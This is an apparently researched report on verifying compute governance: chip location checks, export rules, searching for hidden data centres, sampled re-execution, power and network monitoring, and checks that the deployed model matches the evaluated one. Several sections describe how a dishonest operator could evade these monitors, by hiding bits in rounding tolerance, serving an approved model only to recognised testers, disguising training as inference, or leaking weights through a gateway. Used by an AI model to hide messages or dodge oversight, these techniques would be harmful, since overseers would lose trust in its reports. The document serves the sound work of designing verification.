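Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 in the House and S. 1705 in the Senate) in May 2025 to make such diversion easier to detect. The original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It did not specify a method but required techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at the time. Exporters would also have to report signs of diversion, such as someone disabling the tracking. According to Asianet Newsable, the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026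 kept location verification and reporting, and required the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

The bill excludes kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, so a chip that turned up in the wrong country would keep running. The bill would provide evidence, but any consequences would have to come from prosecutors or from officials who refuse further exports.

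By November 2026 the Senate had included the act and two other bills on chip exports in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to include all three in the final defence package. The next day the package was still unpublished and Congress had yet to vote on it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

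Eastland describes the final version as requiring a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is looser than the 2025 text. An exporter might be able to comply by keeping a verified list of its customers' chips, without measuring where each one is.

Chip companies have raised several objections. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips, and that no secret backdoor could be a good one. This is a strong argument against remote shutdown, which the bill does not require. A delay check needs only a signed reply from the chip and gives nobody the power to switch it off. It still carries some risk, because the software that answers needs a network connection, and a database of where the most valuable chips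 are would attract thieves and spies.

Another objection is that location checks would reduce sales, but they would threaten little of the lawful business that Nvidia is counting on in China. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026. Nvidia would lose the sales that end in smuggling, which the checks are meant to stop, and perhaps some sales to lawful buyers elsewhere who do not want to be monitored.

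Buyers in China and other countries may also suspect that a chip that reports its location to American auditors has hidden functions. Publishing the software would let them inspect what it collects and sends, but they would still have to trust the chip and its firmware.

An industry group that includes Nvidia also said that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia has since weakened that objection by telling some of its customers to use a tracking tool.

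### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would expand its compliance programmes. It will require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company as saying that customers can use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

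The tool is an open-source program that customers install on their servers. It reads data about the chips without changing their settings and sends this data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips but supports attestation only on the last two. The H100, one of the most widely used AI chips, is a Hopper chip, so the auditor has to rely on its data without that cryptographic proof.

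Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count, which also includes other makers' products. According to Infobae, the company has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it applies to or what happens to a customer who refuses. Nor has it explained how auditors will verify location. If the tool relies on reports from the customer's own server, a dishonest customer may be able to falsify them. A delay check is much harder to falsify. For now the requirement is a useful commitment from a supplier that can withhold future chips, but no public evidence shows how well it prevents diversion.

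### Renting chips from abroad

Someone who is not allowed to buy a chip can also use it remotely while it stays where the registry lists it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the US tightened its controls on sales to China. Chinese companies could not buy the chips but could apparently rent time on them in those countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

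The Commerce Department responded with a rule on remote access, filed on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires an export licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give certain companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. It applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

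The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre starts using chips it already owns to serve such a company, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in online shops.

This has the four parts of a condition on use, although it concerns who uses the chips and asks nothing about the safety of the model. The trigger is access to more than 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP), at one data centre or across several linked ones, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000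 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts for about 16,000, and the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

At the speeds in the running example, 750 chips would take more than ten years to train a model using 10^26 operations. But they could run 23 copies of a finished model and generate 32 billion tokens a day. The limit therefore restricts training far more than deployment. A company might also try to rent smaller amounts from several unlinked data centres.

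The evidence about who is using the chips is mostly paperwork. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to the restricted group, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A location check adds little because it cannot identify the person using the chip.

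The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, also has provisions on remote access. Nvidia says it supports putting the new rules into law.

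### Searching for undeclared chips

Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the remote-access rule would find a data centre that nobody has reported. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of an international agreement into three tasks: bringing new chips under control, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules. Countries would declare their chips when they joined and move them into monitored data centres. Production tracking would cover new chips. Inspectors would use cameras and measure power and network traffic at the declared sites, and could cut the power if they could not tell what the chips were doing.

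The three parts support each other. If production tracking works, no new chips can reach hidden sites, so the search only has to find chips that owners hid before the agreement began.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that the search is the part most likely to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. A data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100 chips) usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery that look out of place on a building of its size. Below that, its cooling equipment looks like that of ordinary buildings. In a test they cite, a program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The table applies their figures to the model in the running example, assuming nobody is trying to hide the site.

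| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment | Can outsiders find it? | Copies of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually, by satellite | about 310 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty | about 31 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Very unlikely | 3 |

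Electricity records are not enough to locate chips. A steady load of 0.1 megawatts is typical of the millions of mid-sized businesses in the US, and an operator can generate its own power. Even large sites may go undetected if their operators deliberately hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden data centres with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

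Informants may be more useful than satellites for finding small sites. The Senate's whistleblower bill would pay them 10 to 30% of the fines their information brings in, though it still needed to pass the House when *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* appeared. But small sites employ fewer people who could inform on them.

The limit of 10,000 chips rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Other gaps could make the task harder. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, which may become more useful for AI as algorithms improve. They also assume each country enforces the agreement at home, and do not work out how the United States and China would check each other. Nor do they say what should happen after an inspector finds a hidden site.

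## Checking what a data centre is running

A registry or location check can show that the developer's 1,000 chips are in the declared building, but not whether they were used during the month to serve the model that passed the weapons test, serve a different model or train a new one. To determine that, the verifier needs records of what the chips ran and a way to test whether those records are true.

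### Re-running samples of declared work

Most proposals use the same basic protocol. The prover keeps a record of each workload and gives the verifier a hash of it, which commits the prover to the record without revealing what it contains. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must produce the matching records, and a machine that both sides trust reruns those workloads and compares the results.

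The protocol comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed it for enforcing rules on training. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) In this design, firmware on each chip interrupts the work at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory, and stores a hash of the copy. The moments are random because a prover that could predict them could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

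The prover also keeps a transcript of the training run, with its settings, its data in the order the model saw them, and a series of saved weights called checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It starts from the earlier one, repeats the k training steps in between, and compares its own result, W′, with the later checkpoint that the prover recorded, W. The segment passes if

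‖W − W′‖ < ε,

that is, if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a small tolerance ε. All this happens in a *trusted cluster*, a small group of chips with no outside connection. The prover's data stays inside, and the verifier learns only whether the checks succeeded.

A transcript can pass this test and still be false. The prover might invent a history that ends in the right weights, or claim that the weights were a random starting point and that no training had happened yet. Shavit took the idea of re-running segments from *proof of learning*, a method for proving who trained a model. Other researchers had already found ways to fool that method.

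Shavit suggested several defences. Every run would have to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. The prover would commit to its data and settings before training, when it could not yet know which weights the chip would record. Verifiers could keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Nobody had proved that any combination of such tests was secure, and Shavit left that problem to later research.

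Shavit's design relies on the chip's own firmware, backed by physical inspections of randomly chosen chips. Later work by Baker and colleagues keeps the protocol but considers other sources of evidence as well as firmware, namely separate devices that owners could add to existing chips to read network traffic or power use. They also extend re-running to large-scale inference, which is mostly what a deployment condition needs to cover. The verifier takes a recorded prompt and answer and checks whether the declared model would have given that answer.

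Shavit assumed that a prover might use more computing power to produce a false transcript than it used for the original run. But Baker and colleagues point out that if the verifier can account for all of the prover's chips, the prover has at most the compute that the declared workload would have used available for faking the transcript.

### How many samples a verifier needs

Suppose the developer keeps a record of every answer its cluster generates, and that a fraction f of the records is false. As with an inspector's random sample of chips, the chance that n checks find at least one false record is

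1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The total number of records hardly affects the result. At 43 billion tokens a day and an assumed 500 tokens per answer, the cluster in the running example produces about 86 million answers a day, and 300 checks work as well for a month of answers as for a day's. The checks also take little computing time. The 300 answers contain 150,000 tokens, which one copy of the model on 32 chips would generate in about ten seconds. Re-running them takes even less time, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process its tokens in parallel.

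| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | False answers per day in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 8.6 million |
| 1% | about 300 | 860,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 86,000 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 86 |

Sampling therefore works well for catching a developer who serves the wrong model to many customers, but poorly for finding a few dozen forbidden answers given to one favoured user.

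The formula also assumes that the prover commits to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick. Every piece of work must have a record, because the verifier cannot pick one that does not exist. The records should represent similar amounts of work. If the prover could hide a month of training behind one false record among millions, the verifier would almost certainly miss it. To avoid this, the verifier could give larger workloads a higher chance of selection.

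The formula also assumes that each check gives the right answer. If a check recognises a false record only with probability d, the chance of catching the developer falls to 1 − (1 − fd)^n. If d is one half, the 300 checks would catch the developer 78% of the time instead of 95%. Checks may also reject true records. If they do so 1% of the time, 300 checks on an honest developer will raise about three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is again 95%. The verifier would have to follow up each alarm with a longer test before accusing anyone.

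Shavit's own calculation is for inspectors who sample chips instead of records. It replaces f with the share of chips used in the forbidden run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved a copy of the weights. In one example, a prover with 100,000 H100s uses 314 of them for a year on a run of about 10^25 operations. Each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips in the run save at least one copy in a month. Inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run.

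### Why honest runs give different results

Re-running a model is not a simple check, because the model often doesn't produce exactly the same numbers. Chips round off after each step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

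The order of additions in a real system depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the server handles together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing only the number of requests in a batch altered 0.3% to 0.6% of tokens in two small Llama models. At those rates, roughly 80% to 95% of 500-token answers would differ somewhere. The two texts diverge after the first difference, so comparing complete answers is of little use.

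Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the verifier's copy of the model the text that the provider produced. The copy then predicts each token from the same preceding words as the provider's model did, so one small difference does not invalidate the rest of the comparison.

They also remove the deliberate randomness in the answers. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the server usually adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total:

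total = score + T × random number,

where T, the *temperature*, sets how varied the answers are. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can recreate them. For each token, the verifier subtracts the total of the provider's token from the total of the token it would have picked itself. If the totals are 12.30 and 12.31, rounding is a plausible explanation. If they are 9.00 and 12.31, the provider probably ran something else.

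To set the tolerance, the verifier runs the approved model on trusted hardware and measures the differences that arise without cheating. It then averages them over many tokens and chooses a threshold that batches from an honest provider rarely exceed, for instance 1% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models. With the seed shared, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens were almost always enough to detect that a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits each. Smaller changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because slightly altered models often picked the same token as the original more than 95% of the time.

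The results were worse when the tolerance had to cover several kinds of hardware. For one model, the normal differences between two generations of Nvidia chips hid a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, which the method caught when the verifier used the same equipment as the provider. One widely used software package differed so much from the others that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group for their main analysis. Setting a tolerance therefore also means deciding which chips and software a developer may use.

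A prover can exploit whatever tolerance remains. The tests in *DiFR* covered compression, wrong settings and software faults, but not a model lightly retrained to weaken its safeguards, which would matter more for the weapons condition. The prover can also use the tolerance to send hidden messages. When two tokens have almost the same total, either one will pass, so the prover can choose between them to encode a 0 or a 1.

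Developers could remove most of the differences by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published such software for one of its main models and claims that it slows the model only slightly. The verifier would then need the same hardware and a full log of how the developer grouped its requests, or a program that imitates the developer's chips exactly.

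An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that such imitation takes around 10,000 times as much computing as running the real chip. That is too much for checking everything, but perhaps not for checking samples. The 300 answers above take 300 chip-seconds to generate, so checking them this way would take about 35 chip-days.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Checking a sample of declared work cannot reveal work the developer did not declare. *Compute accounting* addresses this by comparing the declared work with the total amount the chips could have done. If the declared work took up nearly all of the chips' available time, they could have done little else.

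The 1,000 chips in the example have 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the developer declares that they generated 1.17 trillion tokens. At 500 tokens a second per chip, that accounts for

1.17 × 10^12 ÷ (500 × 3,600) = 650,000 chip-hours.

The remaining 70,000 chip-hours may have been idle time, repairs or undeclared work. If the developer had used them all for training, it would have performed about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the 10^26 in the frontier example. But the same hours equal 97 chips working all month, enough to run three copies of an untested model. This kind of accounting is therefore much better at ruling out a large training run than a small deployment.

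The check also depends on the verifier knowing how fast the chips can work. If they can really serve 600 tokens a second, the declared tokens account for only about 542,000 chip-hours. The developer then has 178,000 chip-hours to spare, enough for seven copies, while its declaration shows less than half of that. The verifier therefore needs its own estimate of the best speed a given workload can reach on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. A chip designer the verifier does not trust might also publish false specifications.

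Power meters offer a separate check. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used limits how much work the chips can have done, and a sensor outside the chip does not depend on the operator's hardware or software. Baker and colleagues would look for chips that draw more power than the declared work requires, or for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes how tightly such sensors can limit an operator who is trying to evade them as an open question. Precise accounting might need one sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but would leave a wider margin of error, within which a small deployment could go undetected.

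The verifier might also test whether supposedly idle chips are empty. Baker and colleagues suggest that a monitoring device could fill most of a cluster's memory with random data and then request it back. Chips that can return the data have little room left for a model, which takes up 200 gigabytes in the example. The test shows only what is in memory at that moment, so the verifier would have to repeat it at unpredictable times.

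Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also propose showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They think this kind of verification would be difficult. Re-running needs a data centre that all parties trust, which they call "a tall order", and better algorithms keep reducing the chip-hours a violation takes.

### Recording what leaves the data centre

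Another way to find undeclared work is to monitor the data passing between chips or servers. Baker and colleagues discuss *network taps*, devices that copy this data. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to fit them. Taps between servers are easier to fit, but each would still handle around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

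Cankaya and colleagues instead put their device on the link between the data centre and the outside world. An operator hiding work would have to send the results through this link to use them elsewhere, and the link carries far less data than the connections between servers. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, less than a single tap between servers might have to handle.

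The proposed Secure Gateway Device treats outgoing data as follows.

1. It receives each packet of data before the data centre encrypts it for the internet.
2. It overwrites the technical fields in which a sender could hide information, such as port numbers. The new values come from a digital coin flip. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side can control the result.
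3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can send a message through the gaps between them.
4. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover stores the contents.

Passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre without processing it, let the prover and the verifier monitor each other's equipment. The prover can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. The two sides therefore don't need a processor that both trust, which would be hard for rival states to agree on.

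To audit the data centre, the verifier picks a hash, and the prover sends the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility. The facility reruns the prompts, rebuilds the packets and checks that they produce the same hash. The sampling formula applies here too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false records if one record in a thousand was false.

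These checks could let the verifier read customers' answers if each hash covered too little text. If a packet contained only one token in a standard format, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens in advance and look up each answer token by token. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in a packet or hashing many packets together.

Storage seems affordable. In the worst case, the prover would store 1,260 petabytes a year for the 100,000 chips, on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre and expect more efficient formats to reduce the storage cost greatly.

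Nobody has built the device, so its performance is uncertain. The only test, a simulation written in Python, handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly one 8,000th of the estimated traffic. But Cankaya and colleagues say engineers have already built the main components at much higher speeds, for purposes such as monitoring stock exchanges. They think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months.

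The largest unsolved problem is the tolerance allowed when re-running computations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token and still pass the check. If 200,000 chips each generate 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the chips are always busy and the prover controls every answer.

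At the same rate, the 1,000-chip cluster could leak 50,000 bits a second, or roughly two pages of plain text. Copying out the example's 200-gigabyte model would take about a year, but a developer who secretly ran an untested model could still get written answers out of it. Until re-running is almost exact, the gateway protects much better against the theft of large models than against their hidden use.

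Other leaks are smaller. For example, a prover could fake a chip failure and use its timing as a signal, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate would carry only about a thousand bits a day. They leave open how to limit hidden messages coming into the data centre. They also assume that data can leave only through the gateway, so someone would have to guard the building against radio transmitters, signals sent through the power lines and people carrying out drives.

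### Telling training from inference

A less intrusive check, *workload classification*, uses a chip's power use, memory activity or network traffic to work out what type of job it is doing. In the weapons-test example, it could reveal that a cluster supposed to be serving the approved model is also being used for training, perhaps to change that model after the test. When Shavit wrote in 2023, there was no straightforward way to tell training from other heavy computing, so the proposal had to exempt some chips from monitoring.

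Training leaves a distinctive pattern in power use because the chips work in step, repeatedly processing a batch of data, exchanging their results and updating the weights. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the power use of a whole data centre and finds that training produces a regular rhythm, while the power used to serve customer requests varies over a broad range of frequencies. Serving can still mask the rhythm because it puts more power into the relevant frequencies than training does.

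*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes an earlier study that also shows this difference between training and inference. In training, many servers reach their peak power together, so an operator can fit only about 3% more of them on the same supply. In inference, servers peak at different times, so the operator can fit about 21% more.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether a chip's electrical current reveals what it is running, using a single Nvidia H200. They measured the current ten million times a second and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not seen before. Weight updates were an especially clear sign of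 training.

At 97% accuracy, the classifier would get more than 15,000 of the 518,400 five-second periods in a month wrong for each chip. Averaging many periods helps if the errors are random, but not if the classifier always mistakes a particular program for something else. A dishonest operator would look for such a program. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore made another 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four different ways. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the same problem, using recordings of supply current in which short periods of training are hidden inside declared serving.

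Software measurements are an alternative to electrical sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses activity data from chips running 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, 40 inference jobs and 19 unrelated ones. Its method is meant to avoid slowing the chips down. An earlier method, WAVE, identified inference with 87 to 93% accuracy from detailed counters in the chip, but increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show whether sensors or software work better. As with Fleet Intelligence, the operator may be able to falsify software data unless protected hardware signs it.

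Network traffic can also help show whether a data centre is training a model or running a finished one, since separate copies of a finished model have no updates to exchange. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that classifiers could combine readings from chips and network switches.

*Reinforcement learning* makes all of this harder. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so a cluster that spends 55 minutes of each hour on attempts and 5 on updates will look like it is serving customers for those 55 minutes. A developer can also run the two stages on different chips, in which case the chips producing attempts never perform the update that revealed training in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings.

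The accuracy figures above come from tests that treat training and inference as separate classes, so they may not apply to a mixture of the two, and the verifier would need other signs. After an update, the developer has to send the new weights to the chips that produce the attempts, and that transfer should be visible on the internal network. The attempts also stay inside the data centre, so a gateway on the outside link would record far fewer tokens than the chips generated.

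Reinforcement learning also weakens one of Shavit's defences against false transcripts, because a prover cannot commit in advance to training data that the model produces during the run. Shavit saw no obvious solution. The prover could commit to each batch of attempts as the model produces it, and the verifier could re-run a sample of the attempts like any other inference. Even then, classification would only help the verifier decide where to look. Baker and colleagues consider it too coarse to verify most rules by itself, and a verifier who correctly classifies a chip as serving customers from its power trace still cannot tell from the trace which model it is serving.

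## Checking that the model in service is the model that was tested

A safety evaluation covers a specific set of weights and safeguards, but the system customers use may be different. After the test, the developer may update the weights, fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of data), compress them to save memory, or switch off a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A provider can also serve a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes this substitution as hard to detect from outside.

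*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically inconsistent with the published weights. The providers may have compressed the model or changed its settings for ordinary reasons, so the result does not prove fraud. Even so, a safety test of the published weights may not hold for those 11 services.

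Checking that a company runs the model it claims to run is easier than checking everything its data centres do because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the verifier does not have to account for all the company's chips. The verifier can compare fingerprints of the weights, compare the model's answers with those of a reference copy, or ask for a mathematical proof.

### Fingerprints of the weights

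A hash of a model's weights can identify them. Combined with attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about what it is running, the hash can show that each answer came from the tested model.

1. At the end of the evaluation, the testers hash the weights and put the result in a public register.
2. The developer's server loads the weights into protected memory and hashes them again, along with the program that runs them.
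3. For each answer, the server signs a statement containing both hashes and a hash of the prompt and answer.
4. The customer or regulator checks the signature and compares the hashes with the register.

Nobody outside the company needs to see the weights. The server hashes the model only when loading it, which takes 100 seconds for the 200-gigabyte model in the running example, at an assumed 2 gigabytes a second. It is harder to stop the operator from swapping the weights after they have been hashed. The protected memory would have to prevent this on all 32 chips that run the example model.

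Any change to the weights changes the hash, so comparing hashes cannot show whether the change was harmless rounding or the removal of a safeguard. A developer that serves both a full and a compressed version of a model needs to register two hashes, and someone has to decide whether one evaluation is enough for both. The deployed system also includes standing instructions, filters, settings and tools such as web search, all added by the developer, so the register should hold a *manifest*, a list with a hash for each component.

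Someone also has to read the program that runs the model. Baker and colleagues describe code that switches to a safer model when it receives a question about safety. An operator might then load the approved weights on the server but use them only to answer the testers. The operator could also disguise a second set of weights as ordinary data.

The protected hardware also has weaknesses. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for establishing trust in a chip.

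### Comparing answers with a reference copy

A regulator without access to the server can still send it questions and compare the answers with reference answers. These may come from the approved model running on a trusted machine, or the testers may have saved them during the evaluation. This method needs no special hardware and costs little.

Identifying a model from its answers works well when the models are very different. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes LLMmap, a tool that sends a model eight specially written questions and can distinguish 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy.

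*One Token Is Enough* uses trivial questions with one-token answers. The tester asks the same question many times and records how often each answer comes up. Suppose the approved model, asked for a number from 1 to 10, picks 7 in 60% of cases, and an altered model does so in 50%. About 320 questions would give a 95% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the altered model picked 7 in 59% of cases, the tester would need about 31,000 questions, because the number needed rises with the inverse square of the difference. Even so, one chip in the running example could produce that many answers in about a minute.

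Honest differences in how a model is run are harder to deal with than cost. A provider may legitimately use a different temperature (the setting for how varied the answers are) or add its own standing instructions. A dishonest provider may send only some requests to a cheaper model, so most answers are still genuine. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that, with 200 responses, tests allowing for the same range of honest settings had no power to detect a provider that replaced 10% of its answers.

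The method in *API-TAIL* relies on honest settings affecting all the answers, while a substitute model produces a few very unusual ones. The tester gives the approved model each answer and calculates its *surprisal*, which is higher the less likely the model was to write that answer. The score is

(surprisal − typical surprisal at temperature T) ÷ standard deviation.

Suppose genuine answers score 0 on average and answers from a substitute model average 3. If a provider replaces 10% of a batch of 200 answers, the batch will average about 0.3. An honest provider's unusual settings might raise every score by 0.3 and produce the same average. But if each model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 15 of the cheating provider's answers will score above 2.5, compared with about 3 of the honest provider's.

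The evaluation in *API-TAIL* covered 143,955 responses from 26 honest services and six substitute models. The honest services ran Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, whose weights anyone can download. For a closed model, only the developer and the people it trusts with a copy could calculate the scores. Outsiders usually have limited access, so *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for substitution using only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show users.

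None of these methods is dependable against a provider that makes small changes to the model and tries to hide them. *Referential Security* cites a study by Cai and colleagues that tested such methods against deliberate evasion and found them unreliable for detecting subtle substitutions. Baker and colleagues say a dishonest provider might recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them the approved model, though they think recognising a test may be difficult.

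### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here the statement is that there are weights W for which

commit(W) = c and model(W, x) = y,

where c is the registered fingerprint, x the prompt and y the answer. The verifier sees c, x, y and a short proof, but not W.

To produce the proof, the developer rewrites the model as a long series of simple equations in whole numbers. It then runs the model, records the intermediate values, and uses cryptography to compress the evidence that those values satisfy every equation. A developer that used other weights would almost certainly fail to produce a valid proof. Unlike attestation, the method does not require the verifier to trust the developer's chips, which makes it attractive when the two are rivals.

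*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts the time to check a proof at milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes much longer. In a test reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for one run of Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check.

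Newer systems appear to be faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 41 to 59 seconds for a 512-token text on models with between one and two billion parameters, and 130.6 seconds on a model with 13 billion. The time rose about eightfold for a model about a hundred times larger. But this system is meant to prove how a developer trained a model and covers only selected operations, so its times don't directly show how long it would take to prove answers to customers.

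Baker and colleagues give a much more discouraging estimate, that zero-knowledge proofs take about 500,000 times as much computing as ordinary inference. They compared two speeds for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia A100 chip. Ordinary inference produced 668 tokens a second, while zkLLM took 803 seconds per proof. They count each proof as one token, so the ratio is 803 × 668, or about 536,000.

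They reason that one proof already uses most of the chip's memory, leaving no room to run several proofs at once. But a single proof can cover many tokens, because a model can process a finished text in one pass, as in the 512-token measurements above. If the 803 seconds covered 512 tokens, the overhead would be about 1,000-fold. The 500,000-fold figure is therefore best read as the top of a wide range.

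Even at the lower end, proving every answer is impractical. The cluster in the running example produces 86 million answers a day on 1,000 chips. At 388 seconds per proof, proving them all would occupy about 390,000 GPUs, and that time was measured on a model one-fourteenth the size of the example model. Proving a random sample of 300 answers would take one GPU 32 hours, or about 19 days if the time rose in proportion to model size. This is practical, provided that the developer commits to its answers before it learns which ones it must prove.

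Researchers are also trying to reduce the computing resources that the proofs require. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer's computation separately, so that many machines can work in parallel. Each proof is about 6.9 kilobytes for layers up to 768 values wide, but the layers of Llama-2-7B are 4,096 wide.

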